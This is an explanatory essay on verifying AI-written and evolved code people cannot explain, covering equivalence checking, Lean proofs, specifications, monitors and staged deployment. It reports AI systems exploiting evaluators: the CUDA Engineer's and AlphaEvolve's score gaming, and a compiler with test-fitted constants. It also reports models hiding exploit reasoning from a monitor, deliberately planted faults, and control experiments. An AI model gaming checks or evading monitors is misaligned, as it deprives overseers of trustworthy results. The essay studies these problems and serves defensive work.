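Isolating the evaluator prevents a candidate from changing its own score. The candidate should receive only the input and return only an output, while a separate process keeps the correct answers and measures the time. This would have protected GenProg's answer files, and it should prevent exploits like the CUDA Engineer's, which depended on access to the evaluator's memory. But it wouldn't have stopped a candidate from returning the empty list, which was an ordinary output.

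Lange and colleagues also used language models to screen kernels before testing them on a GPU, since compiling each kernel takes at least a minute. They tuned three screening prompts, each on 30 kernels, half of them faulty. The prompts were right 73% to 82% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. In the full search, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for the forward pass, the calculation that produces a network's output. Screening saves time on hardware tests but can't replace them, because it is wrong about a fifth of the time.

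### Are exploits harder to spot in illegible code?

People found several of these exploits by reading code. The Twitter user examined Sakana's kernels, and GenProg's researchers inspected programs that had suddenly received perfect scores and saw that they were still broken. These exploits would have been harder to find in illegible code.

Finding an exploit takes less understanding than explaining an algorithm. A reader can check whether the output depends on the input, or whether the program uses files and memory it doesn't need, without knowing why the rest works. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that subtracted twice the evaluator's rounding tolerance from every position to stay just inside a strict limit. The effect on the answer was negligible, but even someone who couldn't follow the mathematics would notice that the program was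 adjusting its answer to suit the evaluator.

Exploits that use only ordinary inputs and outputs are harder to find this way. The irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical integration didn't need to contain anything suspicious. The researchers realized something was wrong because the score was impossible. Robert Feldt, who ran the aircraft experiment, became suspicious because the search found nearly perfect solutions almost immediately to a problem he expected to be difficult.

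GPU kernels have a similar limit, since no kernel can process its inputs faster than the chip can read them from memory. An exploit that makes a kernel appear 100 times as fast may well push its measured speed past this limit, but one that adds 10% probably won't. The reported exploits may therefore be mostly large ones. Reading all 17,000 kernels that Sakana first released would take one person about 35 working weeks at five minutes each, so it makes sense to start with the fastest, as the 2026 audit did.

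Surprising results can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm what they believed was the exact range of values for which an inequality holds. The results suggested that the true range was slightly larger. When they examined the polynomials behind these results, they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

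The evolutionary collection includes a similar case. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a multiplexer program that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers assumed the evaluator was faulty, but when they tested the program on every possible input, it was always right. They read the code and found that it relied on the order in which the system applied its rules, so it could leave out some conditions. The program might fail on a system that applies rules in a different order. The researchers could test every input only because the problem was small; for a larger one, they would have needed a proof.

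## What can be proved about a program nobody understands?

A computer can often determine automatically whether two short programs ever give different outputs. This equivalence check doesn't require anyone to understand either program.

### Finding an input on which two programs differ

Suppose a program has to average two 8-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 255, and round down. Here are a readable version and one that a search might produce:

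```
readable:      (a + b) / 2
odd-looking:   (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) shifted right by 1)
```

XOR gives 1 wherever exactly one of the two bits is 1, and shifting right by 1 halves a number and drops any remainder.

The readable version is wrong for 200 and 100. Their sum, 300, doesn't fit in eight bits, so the register keeps 300 − 256 = 44, and half of that is 22. The odd-looking version gets the right answer:

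```
a                     11001000   (200)
b                     01100100   (100)
a AND b               01000000   (64)
a XOR b               10101100   (172)
172 shifted right     01010110   (86)
64 + 86               10010110   (150)
```

To find such an input automatically, a checker translates both programs into formulas over bits. The two inputs give it 16 unknowns, each 0 or 1. AND and XOR take one simple formula per bit. Addition works column by column from the right, as on paper, with a carry c that starts at 0:

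```
sum bit      = a XOR b XOR c
next carry   = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0
```

The checker gives both programs the same inputs and adds the condition that at least one output bit differs. It then passes all the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values of the unknowns satisfying every formula. Any values it finds, such as a = 200 and b = 100, are a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the two programs agree on every input.

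The solver sets a few bits, works out what follows, and when it reaches a contradiction, records the combination that caused it. One contradiction can rule out a huge number of inputs at once, so the solver doesn't have to try them all, and the method often works for 64-bit numbers too. But it can take too long to be practical, especially on code that multiplies or divides.

A counterexample shows that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. If the readable program were the specification, the check would reject the odd-looking one for returning 150. A better specification adds the two numbers in nine bits, enough to hold the largest sum, 510, and then halves the result. By that standard, the odd-looking program is right for all 65,536 pairs, and the readable one is wrong for 32,640 of them, just under half. Tests that used only numbers below 128 would miss all of these errors.

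A person can prove the same result from an identity:

```
a + b = 2 × (a AND b) + (a XOR b)
```

AND marks the columns where both numbers have a 1, which add up to 2 in that column. XOR marks the columns where only one number has a 1, which adds 1. The sum of the two numbers is therefore twice their AND plus their XOR, and halving it and rounding down gives the odd-looking formula. Nothing overflows, because neither of the two parts the formula adds can be larger than the average. This argument works for numbers of any length, whereas the solver's result covers only 8-bit numbers.

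### Checking each result of a compiler

To use this method on real machine code, somebody has to describe the processor in formulas. Bansal and Aiken needed about two weeks to write them for the Pentium's instructions. Memory requires extra conditions, such as that if two addresses are the same, reading from both must return the same data. The checker adds a condition like this for every pair of memory accesses, so the formulas grow quickly.

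Compilers, like superoptimizers, rewrite programs and can make mistakes. LLVM contains about 2.6 million lines of code, far too many to prove correct. Translation validation instead uses a separate tool to compare the program before and after each rewrite. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes such a tool for LLVM, the one later used to check rewrites proposed by language models.

Alive2 checks that the optimized program refines the original, which is a weaker requirement than equivalence. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, have no defined result in LLVM, and a compiler may replace an undefined result with anything. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give the example of an optimizer that replaces a division with code that returns 8888 when the divisor is zero and divides normally otherwise. This is allowed, but the reverse isn't, because it would make a defined result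 undefined.

Refinement also affects the averaging example. In LLVM, an addition can carry a flag that makes its result undefined if the sum doesn't fit. If the addition in the readable average has this flag, a compiler may replace that version with the odd-looking one, since the two agree whenever the sum fits.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and found 121 violations. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The team reported 47 bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication. The test suite had been passing because its tests mostly checked for expected text in the optimized code, such as a particular instruction, and not what the code computed.

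One bug involved adding four signed 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. LLVM regrouped a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d) and kept the flag that means every sum fits in that range. For 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 0, 100 and 0. After regrouping, a + c is 200, which doesn't fit, so the result is undefined. The developers fixed this by dropping the flag.

Alive2 settles only some of the cases it receives. In a test on LLVM's optimization of the database program SQLite, about 12,200 pairs of functions needed checking. Alive2 proved 2,314 correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on around 2,200, and 7,543 used features it didn't support.

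A compiler's developers can also prove the compiler itself correct, so that nobody has to check each result. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Such proofs used to take specialists years, but *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported this one to Lean in six weeks.

### How superoptimizers use counterexamples

The superoptimizers STOKE and Souper use counterexamples to guide their searches. When the exact check rejects a candidate, STOKE adds the counterexample to its tests, so later candidates with the same error fail early. Souper uses a solver both to check candidates and to choose their constants. It finds constants that work for a few inputs, looks for another input on which the resulting candidate fails, and tries again with that input included.

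Loops are harder because a formula describes a fixed number of steps, but a loop can run any number of times. STOKE's developers later dealt with some loops by running both programs on tests and looking for relations between their variables, such as one counter always being four times another. A solver then tried to prove that each pass through the loops preserves these relations. The tests only supply candidate relations for the solver to check, and the proof fails if a candidate is false.

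### Programs that come with evidence

In the methods so far, the person receiving the code does the hard work of finding a proof. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, which moves that work to the supplier. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the code what must be proved, then checks that the supplied proof proves it.

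When code comes with a proof that it is safe, the recipient can check the proof without trusting the supplier or knowing how the code was produced. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered code is also safe. Necula and Lee tested this idea on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select network messages. Their filters were faster than filters that relied on run-time checks. The proofs covered only safety, so a filter that selected the wrong messages could still pass.

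A program can also supply evidence for each answer instead of for its code. Suppose an illegible program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It also outputs the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate, which a short, readable program can check:

```
252 = 14 × 18
198 = 11 × 18
18  = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198
```

The first two lines show that 18 divides both 252 and 198. The third line shows that any number that divides both also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The answer is therefore correct, even if the program that found it has many errors.

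A certificate covers only one answer, so the program may still fail on the next input. If it does, the user will get an invalid certificate or no answer, but won't accept a wrong answer. This is enough for many uses, though not for a program that has to answer every time. Some answers also have no short certificate. For example, the 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers was the certificate for a solver's answer that no solution existed.

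Solvers need this kind of check too. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3, the solver it relies on, that could have led to wrong conclusions. If a solver outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check, users don't have to trust the solver.

### Language models that write the proof too

Language models can now write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), their success rate depended heavily on the language. It was highest in Dafny, where the programmer writes conditions next to the code and a solver tries to prove them. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. Models did worst in Lean, which usually needs a more explicit proof.

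A year later, models had solved almost every task in several Lean benchmarks. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model with no special training, at an average cost of between 6 and 10 cents per task on the three program-verification benchmarks. On one of these, AlgoVeri, the best model in an earlier comparison had solved 23.4% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model had to write | Success |
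|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 2025, in Dafny | program and proof | 82.2% |
| Vericoding, 2025, in Verus | program and proof | 44.2% |
| Vericoding, 2025, in Lean | program and proof | 26.8% |
| AlgoVeri, 2026, in Lean | program and proof | 77 of 77 |
| VERINA, 2026, in Lean | proof only | 188 of 189 |
| NTP4VC, 2026, in Lean | proof only | 585 of 600 |
| AEGIS, 2026, in Lean | proof only | 1,054 of 2,000 |

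The benchmarks contain different problems, so the rise from 26.8% to 100% in Lean isn't a pure measure of progress. The last row comes from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* by Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026). They had a model write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, translated these into Lean, and gave a second system 30 minutes to prove each statement about them. That system had settled all 189 VERINA tasks, but it proved only 52.7% of these statements.

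The Rust programs are harder to prove correct because they use machine numbers, which have a limited range. In a textbook proof about adding up a list, the size of the total doesn't matter. A proof about the Rust version has to show that the total never overflows, that no step reads past the end of the list, and that the loop finishes. These properties can be difficult to prove even if the algorithm is simple.

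### Does the specification say what was meant?

The one VERINA task without a proof was impossible because its statement omitted a necessary condition. The proving system showed this by refuting the statement. A faulty specification is more dangerous when a program can satisfy it, because the proof then succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming tasks with human-written Lean specifications. Three AI agents tried to write their own specifications and prove that these matched the originals. Sosso et al. concluded that 80 of the original specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

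Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they needed "if ... then". For example, a specification might require that a list is not empty *and* the answer is its largest element. No program can satisfy that when the list is empty, because a program doesn't choose its input. Other specifications were so weak that a program could meet them without doing the task. An agent based on Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. These proofs were valid, but they didn't establish that the programs did what was intended.

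Specifications that language models write can require even less of a program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of those included no condition on the result. Dafny had proved that they would finish and follow the language's rules, but nothing general about their answers. The method's example prompt hadn't included such a condition, so, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, the fault lies in counting these programs as "verified".

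They also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose conditions don't refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is incomplete. For example, the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require only that the answer is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification but is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7. A full specification would require that the answer is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

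The specification has the same flaw as the sorting test that accepted an empty list, and replacing that test with a proof wouldn't have fixed it. Tests can help because people often find it easier to give the right answer for 5, 3, 7 than to write a general condition. Checking the specification against a few right and wrong answers would have exposed the flaw.

Sometimes there is no agreed specification. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's documentation was vague about how one common instruction treats undefined values. The instruction had at least five possible meanings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Together they produced wrong code, although each part was consistent with the meaning it relied on. The researchers had to get LLVM's developers to agree on a meaning before they could say which part was wrong.

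### What the formulas leave out

Even with a good specification, a proof covers only what is in its mathematical model of the program. Alive2 checks a limited number of iterations of each loop, so it can't detect an error that appears only later. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen known LLVM bugs, and it caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another a loop that runs about 65,000 times. The other five depended on function calls changing local variables, a possibility that Alive2's model excluded.

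Rounding is another difficulty because, as with GPU kernels, changing the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. Doing the subtraction first would give 1. Even adding zero can change a value, because the format has both a positive and a negative zero, and −0 + 0 gives +0. Alive2 caught LLVM deleting an addition of zero, which could make the result −0 instead of +0. This matters if the program later divides by the result, since 1 divided by −0 is minus infinity.

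A proof that treats rounded numbers as exact can fail badly. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. The standard proof assumes that the noise can take any value, but rounded noise can't, and the set of possible results depends on the true statistic. Slides from Lean (2026) cite an attack by Ilya Mironov that used this dependence to break the protection. They also describe SampCert, a noise generator that Amazon uses and that has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. SampCert's guarantee still relies on the unverified tool that turns its Lean code into the code that runs.

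Most proofs of correctness also leave out time. Suppose one password checker stops at the first wrong character, while a slower one always checks every character. Both give the same answers, so an equivalence check would let an optimizer replace the slow version with the fast one. But the fast version takes longer when more of the first characters are right, so an attacker who measures the time can guess the password one character at a time. The specification has to forbid this leak explicitly, and the model used in the proof has to include enough about timing to check for it.

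Finally, the chip may not behave like the model used in the proof. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into the chip had missing entries. Even a program that had been proved correct would have given wrong answers when it relied on those divisions. Thompson's tone discriminator is an extreme case. No simulation reproduced its behavior, so there was no model on which to base a proof.

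### A verified program that crashed

In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude looked for faults in lean-zip with the proofs and documentation removed. Over about 19 hours, automatic tools ran the program more than 105 million times on varied and damaged files.

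No memory errors were found in the verified code. However, a 156-byte file could crash the program if its header listed a data size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), because the program tried to set aside that much memory without checking the size. The agents had not proved anything about the part that reads these headers.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. When n had its largest value, 2^64 − 1, the sum overflowed to 23, so the program could write far more data than the memory could hold. The readable average also fails because of overflow. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then, and the proofs did not cover it because they assumed that the runtime was correct.

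Researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in CompCert by fuzzing it (running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs). They found bugs in the unproved parts but none in the verified optimizations. In both projects, the proofs were reliable for the parts they covered, so the list of unproved parts was a good guide to where to look for faults.

### What people must still read in a Lean proof

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a reader can skip the proof itself but still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

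The theorem's statement may differ subtly from what a reader expects. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because the result must also be a natural number. A theorem about a program that subtracts may be true only because of this convention. The kernel also wouldn't detect a missing condition or a misplaced "and" in the statement.

The definitions matter because names don't guarantee what a formal statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could even redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The reader has to trace each definition back to ones they already trust, such as those in a well-used library.

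Checking what a theorem in pure mathematics states may require reading only a few pages, however long the proof is. The statement of a theorem about optimized machine code can take much longer to check, because its definitions have to describe what every instruction does. An error in those definitions has the same effect as an error in the specification.

A single Lean command prints the axioms that a proof depends on. Lean's reference manual names three standard axioms that are safe to accept. If `sorryAx` appears in the output, part of the proof is missing. An axiom with `_native` in its name means that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the answer, so the proof also depends on the compiler.

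*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found an operation on text that gave an empty result by Lean's logical definition but returned the whole text when compiled. Using both results, the company's researchers proved that an empty text was not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the usual check marks, but the proof's list of axioms included one marked `_native`.

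The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that relied only on an error in the kernel. Three days later somebody reported the bug in a simple form, and the fix came one hour after that, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda.

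Lean's manual treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends a tool called `comparator` for them. The user writes the statement in a trusted file without a proof. The tool confirms that the submitted proof has the same statement and definitions and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels, so a false proof would pass only if every kernel wrongly accepted it. The user still has to check that the trusted file expresses what they meant.

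## When should people rely on an AI output they cannot explain?

People already rely on a lot of code they can't explain. Programmers seldom read the machine code their compilers produce, and Kleppmann expects them to stop reading AI-written programs too once each program comes with a proof. Others, including many scientists and AI researchers, want an explanation even when an output passes every check. The two sides disagree mainly about how often people can specify everything that matters.

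### The case for checking without explaining

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for relying on systems that come with a guarantee, whether or not anyone understands them. The guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
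- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

An equivalence check on two short programs needs no world model, because the specification covers only their inputs and outputs. A specification for a self-driving car has to cover collisions, so a proof that the car meets it must also model roads and other drivers.

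World models are never perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, the chance that it is safe for n steps in reality is at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n

for ε = 1/10,000:
n = 100:       0.99
n = 1,000:     0.90
n = 10,000:    0.37
```

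A guarantee for a short task can hold despite small errors in the model, but a guarantee for years of continuous operation needs a far more accurate model.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that even an inscrutable AI should supply a proof with each action it recommends, and that hardware should be built to run only code that comes with a proof. They argue that no system can prove something false, however intelligent it is. It might still exploit a bug in the proof checker. They expect neural networks to discover algorithms but doubt that anyone can verify the networks themselves, so they want AI to turn the discoveries into ordinary code with a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this idea and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered,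 but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI is making proofs much easier to produce, which leaves the specification as the hard part. A useful shortcut, which Lean's creator de Moura (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, is to use a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. Superoptimizers have always used specifications of this kind.

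### The case for understanding

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when their statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can measure how uncertain they are about a missile's position, but not the effect of a requirement that nobody thought of. One of their examples is a medical system that chooses treatments to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking them. A proof that the system controls cholesterol as specified would not reveal this omission, but a doctor who saw an explanation of the system's choices might notice it.

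Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system doesn't need to explain its outputs when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and used the system enough to trust it. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that researchers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in AI models because they can't see how the models reach their decisions. He also notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those about mortgages. His argument doesn't automatically extend to a program that a model writes. A model contains billions of numbers, but the program may have only four instructions, which people can check without looking inside the model.

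Scientists often want to understand a result even when they have no doubt that it is correct. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment, and say that scientists would still want to know how it does so. Physicists could confirm Krenn's gravitational-wave detector designs by calculation, and they explained some of the features, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand the overall idea. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports Krenn's view that physics solutions that physicists can't understand are unacceptable, because understanding is the whole goal of physics.

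Krenn and Champion use the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of understanding, which is whether a scientist can recognise a theory's typical consequences without doing the full calculation. Such understanding is useful in practice. After Theseus, another of Krenn's programs, found a way to produce entangled particles, the physicists saw why it worked and extended it to more complicated kinds of entanglement, which a list of correct answers wouldn't have shown them how to do.

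Some physicists are less worried. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow tells Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that future discoveries will use mathematics that AI systems can share with one another but not explain to people, so that trying to understand those discoveries would only slow progress. It still argues for explanations, partly because a system that only predicts is harder to supervise and its limits are harder to determine.

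The two positions differ less than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to read the world model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation. If a specification is complete and the model behind a proof is accurate, an engineer gains little safety from also understanding the program. It is harder to determine which real cases meet those conditions.

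### A compressor, a circuit and a large system

The file-compression program lean-zip comes close. AI Engineer (2026) puts its proof at 32,000 lines, but the main requirement fits on one:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

This plain requirement leaves out the theorem's one-gigabyte limit. De Moura says the limit came from how the AI constructed the proof and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a later version shown by Lean, the user sets the limit.

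The requirement has a larger gap, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it as long as the decompressor did the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller or that other programs can read it. Users have to rely on other evidence for that, such as the existing zlib tests, which the program passed. But anyone can find this gap by thinking about the one-line requirement, without understanding the code or the proof. For small programs like this, checking the result and reading the specification carefully is usually enough.

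Thompson's tone discriminator is at the other extreme, since nobody can prove that it works. Testing supports using it on the original chip within the tested temperatures, which might be enough for a toy, where a mistake does little harm. Without a proof, an engineer designing a medical device would also want to know which physical property of the chip registers the length of a pulse, since that would help predict how the circuit will age.

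A large AI-written system is harder to judge than either. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux and several large databases, but nobody had verified it, and de Moura says it contained fixed values chosen to satisfy its tests. A compiler can at least have a full specification, as CompCert shows. A hospital's record system probably can't, because its staff will keep discovering requirements as they use it and may disagree about them, for example about when a warning should interrupt a doctor.

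Engineers can still prove some properties of such a system, for instance that only authorised staff can open a patient's record. They can also require the code to be divided into parts that a person can follow and change. But the proofs won't cover everything the hospital wants, and no one person will understand all the code, so the hospital will have to limit the harm the system can do when it is wrong.

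### Accidents and deliberate faults

The older cases, such as evolved circuits and superoptimized programs, are only a partial guide to AI-written code. Blind search has no aims, so any fault in what it produces is an accident. Random tests are good at finding accidental faults that affect a reasonable share of inputs. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it is about 0.00005.

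Even for accidental failures, testing takes longer than people often expect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, under the same conditions as normal use.

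These calculations assume that a fault's location is unrelated to the choice of tests. But a capable model might deliberately place a fault where tests are unlikely to find it, and then 100,000 successful tests may provide no more assurance than 100. De Moura makes the same point about human attackers, who can study a set of tests and plant bugs that those tests won't catch. An attacker could also target the model itself by tampering with its training data.

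The contrast isn't absolute, since selection can produce something similar without any intention. In Charles Ofria's experiment, self-copying programs evolved to behave differently under test because the ones that did so survived. But this took many generations of selection against one particular test. A model that can reason about how people will check its work might not need that selection.

A proof is much stronger evidence against deliberate faults than testing is, because it covers every input. Anyone who wanted to plant a fault would have to put it somewhere the specification doesn't cover, so the model that writes the code shouldn't write the specification alone. De Moura adds that a company selling both the AI and the verification would have a conflict of interest, and he wants several independent groups to write proof checkers.

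People can also plant deliberate faults to measure how well their checks find them. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of tools for looking inside the model. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs with deliberate faults, then measured how well a weaker but trusted model, helped by a small number of human reviews, could prevent harm. Such exercises test checks only against the faults people thought of planting, and a more capable model might produce others.

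### A simple monitor with a fallback

Engineers can sometimes use a complicated component safely by having a simple one monitor it. Thompson and Layzell suggested this for evolved circuits in critical applications. A simple circuit, perhaps with a formal proof, would watch for signs of failure and reset the evolved circuit to a safe state. The better engineers understood how the evolved circuit could fail, the easier the monitor would be to design.

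In the 1990s, control engineers developed a similar arrangement called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. If that is about to become impossible, the trusted controller takes over. Lui Sha, who led the work, cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its flight-control system has a complex main controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

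Suppose an illegible program drives a vehicle towards a fixed obstacle at 20 metres per second. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it ten times a second. The monitor has to assume that the program will accelerate as hard as possible until the next check:

```
distance before next check    20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1²  =   2.0 m
speed at next check           20 + 3 × 0.1             =  20.3 m/s
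distance needed to brake      20.3² / (2 × 5)          =  41.2 m
total                                                     43.2 m
```

If the obstacle is more than 43.2 metres away, the program can stay in control until the next check. Otherwise, the monitor applies the brakes. This argument holds regardless of how the program works or what its purpose is, so it covers deliberate faults as well as accidents. But it assumes the brakes work well enough to stop the vehicle within 43.2 metres. On a wet road where they manage only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs about 70.7 metres, and a monitor that still used 43.2 would brake too late.

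*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It describes a machine-checked proof about the software that sits between a model and the outside world and enforces a policy on which actions the model may take. The proof assumes the model may request any action, so it holds regardless of the model's training or intentions. Users still have to trust the policy, the Dafny tools that checked the proof, and a small piece of connecting code. They also have to trust that every action passes through this software. If the model could reach the internet by another route, the proof would not cover what it did there.

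A monitor is useful only if checking is easier than doing the job. A compression program can decompress each file immediately, compare it with the original, and store the original if they differ. But a monitor that could tell whether Thompson's circuit had identified a tone correctly would have to identify the tone itself, so an engineer might as well use the monitor alone. The system also needs something safe to fall back on. A road vehicle can stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a second controller that can fly it.

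### Expanding use in stages

An engineer who can't explain a program can still start by using it only where it has worked before. The new program might first run alongside the old one without controlling anything, so that people can compare the two programs' outputs. It could then take over a small share of the work under conditions close to those of the tests, and gradually move on to harder conditions. At each stage, its record provides evidence about the conditions it has met so far.

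The system also has to detect when it is leaving its operating envelope. For the tone discriminator, a thermometer could switch the circuit off outside the tested temperatures. Software conditions can be harder to measure, because every sensor may give a normal reading even when the combination of inputs is unusual.

The system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could make earlier safety records misleading. Staged use is also weak evidence against a deliberate fault, since a fault meant for important situations might never appear in unimportant ones. Staged use works best with a monitor that limits the damage.

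### Supervising the work as well as the result

The evidence so far has concerned the finished output. Process supervision means also judging the steps that lead to it, as a teacher does when marking each line of a student's working.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared models trained only on their final answers with models trained on each step of their reasoning, using grade-school maths problems. Both kinds of model got about as many answers right, but to get sound steps, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a trained model that imitated such feedback. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

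The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that supervising the steps of a solution could also improve the answers. They used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a model to choose the best of many solutions to a problem. On difficult competition problems, it chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers alone.

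Both experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, where a person can usually tell whether a step is right. But a search that produces tens of thousands of programs has too many steps for people to read, so another model would have to judge most of them.

A model's written reasoning can also stop being informative. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for evaluator exploits in programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the exploits when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model still exploited the evaluator, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. People who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore be careful about rewarding the model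 for reasoning that looks good.

### What certification asks for

Aviation regulators want evidence about both the finished software and how people made it. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes its guidance as a set of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The American regulator, the FAA, has closely matching guidance. The number of objectives depends on what a failure could cause, ranging from none for software whose failure would have no effect on safety to 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

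One of the central demands is traceability. Developers must be able to trace each system requirement through more detailed requirements to the code, and trace the code back to the requirements. They normally have to remove code that serves no requirement. Many evolved programs would have trouble meeting this demand, as would the eleven-instruction version of x AND (x − 1), in which eight instructions contribute nothing to the answer.

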